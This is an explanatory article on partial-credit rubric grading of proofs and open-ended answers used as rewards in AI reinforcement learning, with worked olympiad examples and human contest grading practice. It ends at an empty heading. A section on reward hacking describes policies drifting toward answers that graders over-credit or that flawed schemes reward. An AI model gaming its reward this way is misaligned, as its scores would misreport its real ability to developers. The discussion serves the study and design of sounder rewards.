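# Partial-credit grading for proofs and other answers that cannot be checked automatically

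## What partial-credit grading is and why AI training uses it

Partial-credit grading gives points to an unfinished or flawed answer according to how much of the task it gets right. Schools and mathematics competitions mark written work this way, and AI developers now use the same idea in training. A language model attempts a problem many times, a grader (usually another language model) scores each attempt against a grading scheme, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the higher-scoring ones. The grading scheme lists what earns points, what earns none and what loses points for one specific problem. Much of the literature calls it a rubric, which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's outputs. For mathematical proofs, a model often writes the scheme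 too, working from the problem and a reference solution (one already known to be correct).

### One problem and three attempts

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad with a seven-point grading scheme. The problem concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. The problem assumes that, for some whole number k from 1 to n − 1, every polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one coefficient equal to zero. The contestant must prove that P has a non-real root.

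The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction. It first reduces the problem to the case n = k + 1. Dividing P by each of its n root factors in turn gives n polynomials, each with a zero coefficient somewhere between its first and its last. Only n − 2 such positions exist, so two of the polynomials have a zero in the same position. Dividing P by both of the corresponding root factors therefore gives a polynomial with two zero coefficients in a row, which a polynomial whose roots are all real and different cannot have.

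Under this scheme, an attempt that gives the whole argument scores 7. An attempt that makes the reduction and finds the two polynomials with a zero in the same position, but stops there, scores 3. One that only tries a few particular polynomials and remarks that zero is not a root of P scores 0. An all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 for anything else, gives these attempts 1, 0 and 0. It separates the finished proof from the other two, but gives a real start on the problem the same score as a few examples that make no progress.

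### How scores change the model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It produces answers by sampling, so the same question yields different attempts. Each finished attempt gets a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to make attempts with high reward more probable. A reward of 3 means little by itself, because it may be the policy's best result so far on a very hard problem but a poor result on an easy one. Older methods dealt with this by training a second network to predict the policy's likely reward on each question.

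Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops the second network. As Verma (2026) explains in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the policy writes a group of attempts at the same problem, often eight or sixteen, and the average of the group serves as the point of comparison. Each attempt gets an "advantage":

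advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes the words in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the words in attempts with a negative advantage less likely, and it limits how much any word's probability can change in one step.

Suppose four attempts at the polynomial problem are all incomplete. Under the all-or-nothing reward, each scores 0, so every score equals the mean and the policy doesn't change. If a grader using the seven-point scheme instead scores the same attempts 0, 1, 3 and 0, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.22.

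| Attempt | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Score out of 7 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.82 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 | +1.63 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.82 |

The policy moves towards attempt C and away from A and D. Attempt B earned a point, but that is average for this group, so it has no effect.

When every other attempt in a group scores zero, dividing by the standard deviation gives an attempt with one point for a small step the same advantage as a complete proof. The top attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 whether the group is scored 0, 0, 1, 0 or 0, 0, 7, 0. The single point therefore pushes the policy as hard as a full solution would, even if it was given by mistake. Some versions of GRPO, including the one in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), leave out the division. The two advantages are then 0.75 and 5.25, which preserves the difference in size.

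### When success is too rare

A group of attempts offers a useful comparison only if it contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts is mixed in this way with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, as *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. When p is very small, this is roughly G times p. A policy that solves a problem once in a thousand tries, working in groups of sixteen, gets a mixed group about 1.6% of the time. It learns nothing from the computing time spent on the other groups.

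In one extreme case, Verma's first serious training run used a task beyond the model's reach and an all-or-nothing check, and the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. *Max Out GRPO Signal* calls such problems the "dead zone", and on its set of hard problems ordinary GRPO solved only about 35%, even with sixteen tries at each. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that models performed worse when every attempt failed on a larger share of problems, with a correlation of −0.86. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a worse model fails more problems anyway, but GRPO still gets no learning signal from a group of attempts that all score zero.

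Researchers usually throw such problems out. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a project at the chip company NVIDIA, kept only problems that its model solved in one, two or three of four attempts, which left 9,597. Its training program also replaced groups in which every advantage was zero. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on olympiad proofs with scores from 0 to 7, but still removed the problems on which no attempt succeeded. Filtering saves computing time, but it means the policy never practises on the problems it is furthest from solving. Partial credit makes it possible to keep some of these problems, provided that the failed attempts differ in how far they got.

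### When no program can check the answer

Partial credit is also used because some answers cannot be checked automatically. A program can compare a number with the correct one or run code against tests, but it cannot decide whether a proof in ordinary English holds or whether medical advice is good. A person or an AI model has to read such answers, and a written grading scheme gives that reader specific things to look for.

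The two difficulties often occur together, but either can occur alone. A problem with a numerical answer may be so hard that no attempt ever gets the number. The policy may solve a proof problem half the time, in which case a grader could mark each proof right or wrong. Grading by judgement does not require partial credit. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test on the problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in which a proof got 7 if it was complete and 0 if any step it depended on was unproved. The verifier of Moshkov and colleagues has one middle mark, 0.5, for a proof that is generally correct with minor errors or omissions. This separates a nearly finished proof from a finished one, but the half-done attempt at the polynomial problem would still get 0.

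### Why a correct final answer is not enough

Ma and colleagues argue that training on problems with numerical answers does not teach a model to write sound proofs, because many proof problems have no final answer to check, and where one exists, the reasoning that leads to it may still contain serious errors.

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured the second effect in *The Open Proof Corpus* by having people with olympiad experience read the proofs in model solutions with correct final answers. Only 59.5% of these answers from OpenAI's o3 came with a correct proof. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got a similar share of final answers right and lost only 8% when the judges also required a valid proof. The exact figures have surely changed since these 2025 models, but two models with nearly equal answer scores can still differ greatly in the quality of their proofs, and a reward based on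 answers alone would be nearly the same for both.

More recent models still reach correct answers by methods that would not pass as derivations. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looked for correct answers that came from guessing, numerical search or enumeration instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. It found them in 2.2% of cases on common problems and 28.3% on olympiad-level ones. Across frontier models, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers counted as correct were of this kind. The automatic judge that produced these numbers caught only about 61% of the cases that human experts flagged, so the true rates are probably higher.

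However, the category includes more than invalid proofs. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the problem asks for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model estimated the rough size of the primes, tested nearby odd numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. Yet a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves the answer correct. A model that checks three cases and states a general rule has established much less, but a check of the final answer would pass both solutions.

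### What a formal proof checker can and cannot do

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A person or a model writes both the statement and the proof in it, and a program checks that every step follows. If the proof passes, the formal statement is true, and the result doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. This check is close to ideal as a reward because it is very hard to fool and requires no expert time.

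Checking proofs in Lean leaves two gaps. Lean can establish that a formal statement has been proved, but someone still has to make sure that the statement means the same thing as the original question. Ma and colleagues note that automatic translation of ordinary proofs into formal language is brittle, so a sound English proof can fail in Lean because of a bad translation. The second gap matters more for partial credit. Lean only passes or fails a proof and doesn't measure how far an incomplete informal argument has come. An all-or-nothing reward from Lean therefore produces the same empty groups as any other all-or-nothing reward.

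*ProofGap* (2026) gives reason for caution about scoring a formal proof more finely by splitting it into pieces and counting those that pass. Its test asks models to formally fill single gaps taken from worked solutions, then to prove the entire exercise. Given eight tries, the two best models filled 87.9% of the gaps but proved only 21.4% and 13.9% of the exercises. The difference was larger on problems about definite and indefinite integrals, where models filled 72.5% to 92.5% of the gaps but proved at most 2.5% of the exercises. Much of the difficulty evidently lay in choosing the right intermediate results and fitting them together. A count of finished pieces would measure little of that skill, and someone would still have to decide which pieces to count and what each is worth.

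### Which problems are still hard enough

Olympiad problems are no longer too hard for the strongest systems to learn from. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their AI systems had scored 100% on that year's IMO, according to *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, an AFP report in The Standard. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four other leading models and reported that each scored 42 out of 42.

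So for these systems, the case for partial credit now rests on research problems. Models have solved some of these completely, including an 80-year-old question of the mathematician Paul Erdős that an OpenAI model settled in May 2026. Results on a fixed set of problems are more mixed. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes First Proof, in which four publicly available systems tried ten unpublished research problems and mathematicians judged the answers. The best system solved six, and three problems were not solved by any system. Johannes Schmitt, a member of the winning team, said that some of the failed attempts lacked one critical idea, while others had the right basic approach but could not complete the details. An all-or-nothing reward would give these attempts the same score as nonsense.

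Smaller models still train on olympiad proofs, and most published training recipes are for these models. Qu and colleagues' model, which has 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), scored 40% on a standard set of olympiad proof problems. It scored 57% when it could work through repeated rounds of up to two million tokens (word fragments) per problem. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) reports that a model with 30 billion parameters earned full marks on ten of twelve recent olympiad problems.

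### Reward hacking, grader error and scheme flaw

The much larger NVIDIA system of Moshkov and colleagues officially entered the 2026 IMO and scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal line. Its own verifier had estimated roughly 32, as did a separate jury of models that graded the proofs afterwards. The difference came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point each. The models over-credited these attempts, meaning they gave them more points than an expert would. Here the error only made an internal estimate too high, but if such scores serve as rewards, training makes the over-credited kind of proof more common.

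Reward hacking is the general name for this outcome, in which the measured reward rises but what it was meant to measure does not improve. It can happen without any intention to cheat, because training moves the policy towards whatever scored above the group average, regardless of why it scored well. Verma recommends graded rewards as a fix for empty groups, but warns that a reward with more possible values can be gamed in more ways.

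Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of wrong reward: verifier failure, here called grader error, and rubric-design limitations, here called scheme flaws. A grader error occurs when the grader misapplies a sound scheme. For example, the scheme for the polynomial problem gives no points for merely stating a theorem, so the grader is wrong to award the two points for the last step to an attempt that only names Rolle's theorem, which that step can use. A scheme flaw occurs when the scheme rewards the wrong thing and the grader follows it faithfully. If the scheme for the polynomial problem had offered a point for observing that zero is not a root of P, a perfect grader would give that point to every attempt that copied the remark from the problem statement.

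Which repair can work depends on this distinction. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on medical and science questions and had a panel of three stronger models rescore the answers under the same schemes. Using a better grader during training removed much, but not all, of the false credit. Even after training with the better grader, judges given the schemes preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the model from before training.

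## How a grading scheme is written and applied

A person or model can introduce a scheme flaw when writing the scheme, or a grader error when applying it. Most automated systems use separate model calls for these two steps. Other projects have copied the method of Ma and colleagues. Qu and colleagues, for example, used it to write the schemes for their training problems.

### Writing the scheme

Ma and colleagues collected 145 proof problems from six competitions, along with all the available human-written solutions. They gave each problem and its solutions to Gemini 2.5 Pro and required it to write a grading scheme with separate lists of checkpoints, zero-credit items and deductions. They chose this model after experts compared its schemes with those of o3. The three-list division follows grading guidance by Evan Chen, who publishes the marking schemes of a US student olympiad.

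The checkpoints are intermediate results, each worth a whole number of points. At least four of the seven points must go to the main idea and at most three to routine work. Each checkpoint is tagged either "additive", meaning its points add to the rest, or "max k", meaning its group can earn at most k points. If two checkpoints fill the same logical gap, the grader awards points only for the one worth more.

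When a problem has more than one known solution, the model writes a separate chain of checkpoints for each, and the grader counts only the chain with the highest subtotal. Without this rule, an attempt that starts two solutions could earn the early points from both and outscore an attempt that gets further along one.

The zero-credit list covers restatements of the problem, dead ends and conjectures without proof. Each deduction is either a flat penalty of one or two points or a cap, such as "at most 5 out of 7". The grader applies only the largest deduction instead of adding them up. Slips in notation or arithmetic are not penalized unless they break the argument. If an attempt contains several proofs, only the best one counts, but proofs that contradict each other can trigger a separate cap.

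The model also has to check that no combination of checkpoints exceeds 7 points and that at least one chain allows a full 7. Ma and colleagues tell the model to treat the official solution as correct and not to repair or criticise it. This keeps the task simple, but any error in the official solution passes into the scheme.

### Scoring an attempt

Grading is a separate call and can use a different model. The grader receives the problem, the reference solution, the scheme and the attempt. It returns a score from 0 to 7, a list of errors and a written assessment of which checkpoints the attempt earned and which deductions apply. The final version of Ma and colleagues' grader, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times on each attempt and takes the median score.

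The researchers wrote several sets of instructions for the grader. The strict set requires it to follow the scheme as written. The flexible set treats the scheme as advisory and ranks four considerations: whether the reasoning is valid, what the problem requires, what the scheme lists, and how the reference solution proceeds. It gives credit for an intermediate claim only if the attempt justifies it, and a plausible claim with a thin justification earns a conservative share of the points. The strongest grader did better with the flexible instructions, while weaker ones did better with the strict set.

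Dividing the score by 7 gives a reward between 0 and 1. Ma and colleagues used the scores to pick the best of several proofs, not to train a model, but using them for training requires no other change. The division by 7 is optional in standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so scores out of 7 and scores out of 1 produce identical advantages. The scale matters in versions of GRPO that skip that step, or if the training program combines the score with other rewards.

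### The scheme at work on the polynomial problem

The generated scheme for the polynomial problem has four additive checkpoints:

1. Reduce the problem to n = k + 1 and set up the argument (1 point).
2. Show that two of the n polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position (2 points). This is a pigeonhole argument: with more objects than places, two objects must share a place.
3. Deduce that removing both of the corresponding root factors leaves a polynomial with two zero coefficients in a row (2 points).
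4. Prove the lemma that such a polynomial cannot have roots that are all real and different (2 points, or 1 for a partial proof).

The scheme caps the score at 3 if the attempt stops after the pigeonhole step, at 5 if the lemma is flawed and at 6 if the reduction has no justification. It deducts one point for a minor gap, such as not using the fact that two roots differ.

Here is how the scheme applies to three invented attempts.

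| | Stops after the pigeonhole step | Lemma only partly proved | Complete proof by another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared zero position (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two zeros in a row (2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Lemma (2) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of checkpoints | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Cap that applies | 3 | 5 | none |
| Score | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Reward | 0.43 | 0.71 | 1 |

The cap does not change the score of an attempt that stops after the pigeonhole step, because the checkpoints already add up to 3. The cap of 6 for an unjustified reduction usually has no effect either, since an attempt without a justified reduction should not get the first point. These caps limit the score in case the grader has been too generous with the checkpoints.

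The lemma cap lowers the score of an attempt that proves half the lemma and does everything else, from the 6 points its checkpoints give to 5. An attempt that skips the lemma but does everything else also ends with 5. The point for a partial proof therefore helps only attempts that lost points earlier, not those closest to finishing. A policy that already does everything else gains two points by proving the whole lemma but none by proving half of it.

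The scheme also leaves unclear whether the cap applies. It imposes the cap when the lemma is "flawed", and a grader could decide that a correct but unfinished proof is incomplete rather than flawed, and give 6. Both readings are reasonable, so two careful graders could differ by a point because of the wording alone.

The complete proof by another route begins with the same reduction and assumes that all the roots are real. If leaving out either of two different roots made the same inner coefficient zero, removing both would leave two zero coefficients in a row. The proof rules this out with Newton's inequalities, which hold for the coefficients of any polynomial whose roots are all real. Each inner coefficient can therefore be made zero by leaving out at most one of the roots. There are n roots and only n − 2 inner coefficients, so leaving out at least one of the roots must give a polynomial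 with no zero coefficient, which contradicts the condition in the problem.

A very literal grader could give this proof 3 points, one for the reduction and two for the zeros in a row. The proof never exhibits two polynomials with a zero in the same position, because it proves that no such pair exists. The scheme also offers the lemma points for a proof by Rolle's theorem or Descartes' rule of signs, and this attempt uses neither. The finished proof would then earn the same reward as the one that stopped halfway.

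Under the flexible instructions, the grader first checks that the proof is valid and then matches each step to the checkpoint with the same logical role. The count at the end replaces the pigeonhole step, and Newton's inequalities replace Rolle's theorem. The proof meets all four checkpoints and no deduction applies, so it scores 7. Ma and colleagues similarly asked their human graders to use the scheme as a detailed reference and not as a rigid checklist.

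This is the right treatment, but it makes grading harder because the grader must verify an argument that isn't in the reference solution. An unfinished attempt by another route is even harder to grade, because its steps may not correspond to anything in the scheme.

### Matching the reference and weighting the hard steps

One way to handle other routes is to have more reference solutions. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, collected many solutions per problem from the Art of Problem Solving forum, where olympiad contestants discuss problems. Their procedure has five steps, each a single model call:

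1. Reduce each forum solution to between two and five main steps, group the solutions that have the same main steps in the same order, and keep a clear example from each group.
2. Reduce the attempt to its main steps and find the example that agrees with it for longest from the start.
3. Break that example into its main insights and the smaller steps that each one requires.
4. Distribute seven points among the main insights and write rules for partial credit.
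5. Look for errors in the attempt, both directly and by checking for contradictions with the reference, and score what remains.

The complete proof by Newton's inequalities would be easier to score under this procedure if someone on the forum had posted a similar one, because the grader would then have a scheme written for that approach and would not need to translate the proof.

In one version of the procedure, step 3 also estimates how hard each insight is to find. The model gives each insight an "approachability" score based on how likely a competent olympiad contestant working on the problem would be to think of it. A score of 1 means very few contestants would think of it, and 5 means it is a standard opening move. The score reflects how hard it is to see that a technique applies to this problem, so a famous theorem can still get a low score if nothing in the problem suggests it. Step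 4 gives more points to the less approachable insights: about 3 or 4 points for a score of 1, 2 or 3 points for a score of 2, 1 or 2 points for a score of 3, and usually 1 point for higher scores.

Suppose a model rated the reduction in the polynomial problem at 5, the pigeonhole step at 2, the two zeros in a row at 4 and the lemma at 3. The seven points could then be split 1, 3, 1 and 2, and the attempt that stops after the pigeonhole step would score 4 instead of 3. A different judgment of which steps are hard would change the split. Ma and colleagues also reserve most of the points for the main idea, but they do not ask the model to rate each step and give reasons before it assigns points.

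Mahdavi and colleagues allow half-point deductions within an insight. If an insight worth two points needs four smaller steps, an attempt that completes two gets 1 point and an attempt that completes three gets 1.5. The final score is a whole number, so some of this detail is lost.

Another version awards points for proving milestones, which are intermediate statements, in the same or an equivalent form. Grading with both milestones and approachability was less accurate than grading with either alone. Mahdavi and colleagues think the two ideas conflict, because approachability describes a step in one particular solution, while an attempt can reach a milestone by a different route.

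Their rules for unfamiliar approaches are stricter than Ma and colleagues' flexible instructions. A different main step earns credit only if it reveals the same structure in the problem, agrees with the facts in the reference solution and is fully justified. An incomplete step earns nothing, even if its core idea is correct. This prevents vague but impressive ideas from getting too much credit. But as a training reward, it would also favour approaches already on the forum, since half of a new solution would not earn the credit that half of a known one would.

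Of the five calls, only matching and grading have to run for every attempt. The other three group the references, analyse them and write the schemes. These do not depend on the attempt, so a trainer can run them once per problem and store the results.

### Weighted yes-or-no criteria

Outside mathematics, most schemes are lists of criteria that an answer either meets or does not. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) is a typical example of how a model writes one. The prompt supplies a question and a reference answer and asks for a list of criteria, each with a title, a description and a weight. Each criterion is categorized as essential, important, optional or pitfall. The prompt describes the reference answer as ideal but not necessarily exhaustive, and instructs the model to use it only for guidance. A proof scheme can rely more heavily on its reference, because a correct proof is complete, while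 a good medical answer may leave out something that another good answer includes.

The usual score, as Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, set it out, is the share of the total weight that the answer has earned:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met ÷ sum of all the weights

Suppose a question about a painkiller is graded on three criteria. The answer should give the maximum daily dose (weight 5), say when to see a doctor (weight 3) and use plain language (weight 2). An answer that gives the dose in plain language but does not say when to see a doctor earns (5 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.7.

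Some schemes also include criteria with negative weights, which describe faults. Mahmoud and colleagues give a formula that credits the answer for each fault it avoids:

reward = (weights of the positive criteria met + sizes of the negative weights avoided) ÷ sum of the sizes of all the weights

If we add a criterion with weight −5 for recommending a second product that contains the same drug, the absolute values of the weights sum to 15. The earlier answer then earns (7 + 5) ÷ 15 = 0.8 if it doesn't recommend such a product, and 7 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.47 if it does.

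The formula keeps the reward between 0 and 1, but it also gives credit to a blank answer. A blank answer meets none of the positive criteria and avoids the fault, so it scores 5 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.33. An answer that gives the correct dose in technical language, does not mention the doctor and recommends the second product gets the same score. That may be fair in this example, since the advice is dangerous, but anyone setting the weights should know that each negative criterion raises the reward for a blank answer. Every weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' own data was positive, so the two formulas agree there.

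Both formulas describe additive schemes. *Rubrics as Rewards* defines an essential criterion as one whose omission invalidates the response, but if its criteria go into a weighted sum, an answer that omits an essential criterion loses only that criterion's weight. In the painkiller example, an answer that never mentions the dose can still earn half the reward. To make the omission invalidate the answer, the scheme would need to cap the score when an essential criterion is missing.

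Yes-or-no judgements also do not allow partial credit within a criterion. If the four checkpoints of the polynomial problem were criteria with weights 1, 2, 2 and 2, the attempt with a partly proved lemma would get either 5 ÷ 7 or 7 ÷ 7, depending on how the grader read the word "proved". The scheme could split the lemma into smaller criteria or allow more than two levels of credit. The grader in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion, where 0.5 covers answers that are partly correct, incomplete or contain minor errors. For criteria that a program can judge, the grader only extracts the relevant value from the answer and passes it to a scoring tool, which gives the score.

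### Proof obligations with a ceiling

*RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) combines weighted criteria with a cap and automatic checks. Its twelve problems come from retrograde chess analysis, in which the solver works out how a game could have reached a given position. In seven of them, the solver must produce a legal game that reaches the position in an exact number of moves. A program can replay the game, so grading these problems needs no judgement, and the reward is all or nothing. A legal game that reaches the position two moves late (counting each player's moves separately) gets 0. One game of the wrong length got 0, though it would have earned 27.5% under a scheme that credited its reasoning.

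The remaining five problems require a proof. In four of them the solver must find the only possible sequence of final moves, and in the fifth both possible last moves, and must rule out every alternative. For each problem, a model uses the reference solution to write up to ten proof obligations with weights that add up to 100, and Pricope reviews and then freezes the list. In problem R01, the correct six-move ending is worth 25 points, an argument about how many captures each side can have made is worth 15, and ruling out a knight as an early captured piece is worth 12.

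A model grader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, gives each obligation no credit, half credit or full credit. The provisional reward is

reward = (sum of weight × credit over all obligations) ÷ 100

For each obligation it credits, the grader must quote the passage in the attempt that earns the credit. A program confirms that the quotation appears in the attempt, adds up the score, and overrides the grader's judgment on whether the final moves are correct. Checking the quotation prevents the grader from crediting an argument that is missing from the attempt, but it cannot show that the quoted argument is sound.

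A wrong ending, an incomplete proof or a fatal error limits the reward to 0.90. On R01, this limit matters mainly for attempts with the correct ending. A solver who omits only the final check of the moves, worth 5 points, earns 95 points, but the limit reduces the reward to 0.90. With a wrong ending, even an attempt that earns half credit for the sequence and full credit for everything else gets only 87.5 points, already below the limit.

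Partial success counts differently in the two kinds of problem. On problem R0178, two attempts that found the correct 36-move ending earned 88% and 90%, despite gaps in their proofs that nothing else was possible. On R02, an attempt concluded that the position could not occur, contradicting the task's assumption that it could, but still earned 47% for valid deductions. If GRPO compared that attempt with others that scored 16%, it would reinforce the whole text, including the false conclusion.

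### Additive or capped, literal or flexible

These designs make different choices on three points that affect the reward directly.

| Design | How points combine | Other routes to the answer | Grading calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Additive, with caps and flat deductions | Flexible, or literal under the strict instructions | One, repeated five times in ProofGrader |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | Additive, with half-point deductions within an insight | Uses the closest reference; other steps must be complete | Two: matching and grading |
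| Yang and colleagues | Additive, no cap | Literal: each criterion is met or not | One for all criteria |
| Pricope | Additive, with a ceiling of 0.90 | Accepts any sound equivalent proof | One, followed by automatic checks |

The size of the cap determines how much the final step of a proof is worth. Under the polynomial scheme, an attempt with a flawed lemma can score at most 0.71, so repairing the lemma adds at least 0.29. Under Pricope's ceiling, going from a nearly complete proof to a complete one can add as little as 0.10. A purely additive scheme has no fixed gap, so the last step adds whatever weight the scheme assigns to it.

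Human-written olympiad schemes can be much less additive than any of these. Ma and colleagues included one by Evan Chen in an alternative version of their prompt. The problem is to determine whether infinitely many whole numbers contain the digits 2, 0, 2, 3 in a row in every base from 4 to 10,000. An incomplete solution can earn 1 point for showing that one such number leads to infinitely many, 1 for a serious attempt at a construction that fails at the main difficulty, or 2 for a specific further idea. These points are not added together, so an attempt that does not overcome the main difficulty gets at most 2. A complete solution gets 7, minus one or two points for small flaws. If a policy were trained on such scores, its failed attempts would all get similar rewards, and the reward would jump when it overcame the main difficulty. With an additive scheme the reward would rise more gradually,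 but some points would go to steps that do not help overcome that difficulty.

The number of calls is mostly a trade-off between compute and focus. Yang and colleagues score the whole list of criteria in one call. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, uses a separate call to score each criterion from 0 to 2, and the program then divides the score by 2. For sixteen attempts and ten criteria, this takes 160 calls instead of 16, but a good impression of one part of the answer is less likely to affect the grader's judgement of another. This approach suits proofs less well because their steps depend on each other. A grader that sees only the checkpoint about two zeros in a row may miss that the attempt derived it from a false claim in the reduction.

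A grading call can fail, or the grader may be unsure. Pricope records no reward when the judgement is uncertain or the output is malformed, and leaves the attempt out of training until someone has reviewed it. *Writer-R1* (2026), a system for training models on creative and other open-ended writing, instead assigns a fixed reward of 0.4 when the grading call fails or returns no valid scores. This reward doesn't depend on the quality of the text, but it still affects training. If the other attempts in the group average 0.7, the policy becomes less likely to produce text like the ungraded attempt, and if they average 0.2, it becomes more likely to. Leaving the attempt out avoids this, but if graders are most often unsure about unusual proofs, the policy would seldom learn from them.

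## What human examiners have learned about partial credit

Mathematics contests have given partial credit for decades, long enough for contestants and coaches to adapt to it. Evan Chen, whose scheme for the digit problem appeared in the previous section, coaches olympiad students, runs the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO) and has graded at the IMO.

### Essentially solved or essentially unsolved

Chen, blogging as vEnhance (2024), in *Against exploitable rubrics*, describes the convention that the IMO and the USA Mathematical Olympiad used to follow:

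| Score | What the attempt contains |
|---|---|
| 7 | A full solution |
| 6 | A tiny slip that the contestant could have repaired |
| 5 | A small gap or mistake away from the central argument |
| 2 | A lot of real progress |
| 1 | Some significant progress |
| 0 | Special cases, busy work or many pages that lead nowhere |

The grader first decides whether the contestant has essentially solved the problem. If so, the mark starts at 7 and goes down, and if not, it starts at 0 and goes up. *Guidance for problem captains* (Chen, 2025), a manual for people who write marking schemes, keeps 3 and 4 mainly for strange cases and two-part problems. Another grader's blog post, *some musings for october* (2022), describes sorting scripts into the same two groups before reading them closely, although it allows a 3 for serious progress that could be extended to a full solution.

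To keep the two piles apart, graders often do not simply add points. In a two-part problem, each half alone might earn 2 points and both together 7, which graders write as "2 + 2 = 7". Four opening observations, each worth a point alone, might earn 2 in total. A full solution can lose a point for omitting the base case of an induction, but an unfinished one may earn nothing for proving it.

A 2021 USEMO problem asks for all whole numbers n such that 2^n − 1 has exactly n divisors. A complete solution earns 7 points. The correct list of answers alone earns 0, and so does ruling out special cases such as odd n. On one route to the solution, proving that a certain factor of 2^n − 1 is a square earns 2 points, and proving that n is a power of two or three times a power of two earns 3. A contestant who proves both gets 3, because only the higher score counts.

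Even a scheme that Chen labels "totally additive" gives extra points for a complete proof. It gives 1, 1, 2 and 0 points for four steps of a geometry proof, a total of 4, but a contestant who has all four steps has finished the proof and gets 7. The last step therefore adds three points for a contestant who has done the other steps, though it earns none by itself.

As a result, a contestant's total is close to seven times the number of problems solved, plus what Chen's *Contest Rules FAQs* call "pocket change". A contestant who leads another by more than a few points has solved more problems.

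### Putnam scores

The Putnam competition for North American undergraduates has twelve problems worth 10 points each, and its marks show the same gap in the middle. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) publishes the marks of the top 507 of 4,329 entrants in MAA's *2025 Putnam Announcement of Winners* (2026). They handed in 3,556 answers:

| Score out of 10 | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
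| 8 to 10 | 2,162 | 60.8% |
| 3 to 7 | 139 | 3.9% |
| 0 to 2 | 1,255 | 35.3% |

No answer scored 5 or 6, and 118 of the 139 middle marks were 3s on the first two problems. Entrants' totals also cluster around the points for whole problems. Exactly 10 points was the total for 353 entrants, while only 12 finished with 6 or 7. These figures cannot show whether graders avoid the middle of the scale or students who find the main idea usually finish the problem.

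Because the grading is so strict, scores provide little information about most entrants. About 40% of entrants scored zero in 2025, and the median was 2 points out of 120. With so many people tied at the bottom, the first point also has a large effect on rank. In 2006, when a team's result was the sum of its members' ranks, a member with one point added 1,266.5 to that sum, while a member with zero added 2,501 (Gallian, 2012).

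### Additive schemes and how contestants exploit them

Chen has noticed that a growing number of IMO marking schemes divide the seven points into chunks and add up those a contestant earns. The procedure of Mahdavi and colleagues produces schemes of this type. Such schemes usually give more credit to unfinished work.

Chen argues that a scheme's exact scores matter, not just the order in which it ranks attempts, for two reasons. First, contests add the scores of six problems, so the size of each score affects the final ranking. Second, and more importantly, this year's schemes resemble last year's, so contestants learn what tends to earn points.

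Under the older convention, a contestant's best strategy is to solve as many problems as possible, so small amounts of credit come from work they were doing anyway. Chen calls a scheme exploitable if knowing it would encourage a contestant to do anything other than pursue that strategy. He associates exploitability with generosity, since each extra item that earns credit is another thing to aim for. But a scheme could be generous without being exploitable if, for example, it gave many points for a hard lemma that everyone needs, which wouldn't change how anyone works.

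Chen's examples involve contestants at every level. A beginner who expects to solve nothing can work out the cases n = 1 and n = 2, because these sometimes earn points. Contestants can learn that one half of a "find all" problem is usually easier and work on that half. Even a strong contestant may give up on the hardest problem and look for small items that the marking scheme might reward. Everyone has to decide how much time to spend writing down easy observations. Chen cites the 2018 IMO, where proving that the numbers in Problem 2 cannot be zero earned one point. As a coach, he felt he would have to tell his students that such remarks can earn a point.

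Another example is a geometry problem that a contestant could in principle solve with coordinates. Alice sees that the algebra will be too messy to finish in time and drops the idea. Bob starts calculating, gets stuck after five pages and writes that the result follows by simplification. The IMO traditionally gives no credit for such an unfinished calculation. Chen thinks this is right because Alice showed better judgement. If Bob's pages earned points, coaches would have to train students to write down setups they could not complete.

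Chen once wanted the IMO to publish its marking schemes, but he now hesitates because students would find items in them to pursue for marks. He still publishes the USEMO schemes in full because he believes contestants cannot exploit them.

### The case for generosity

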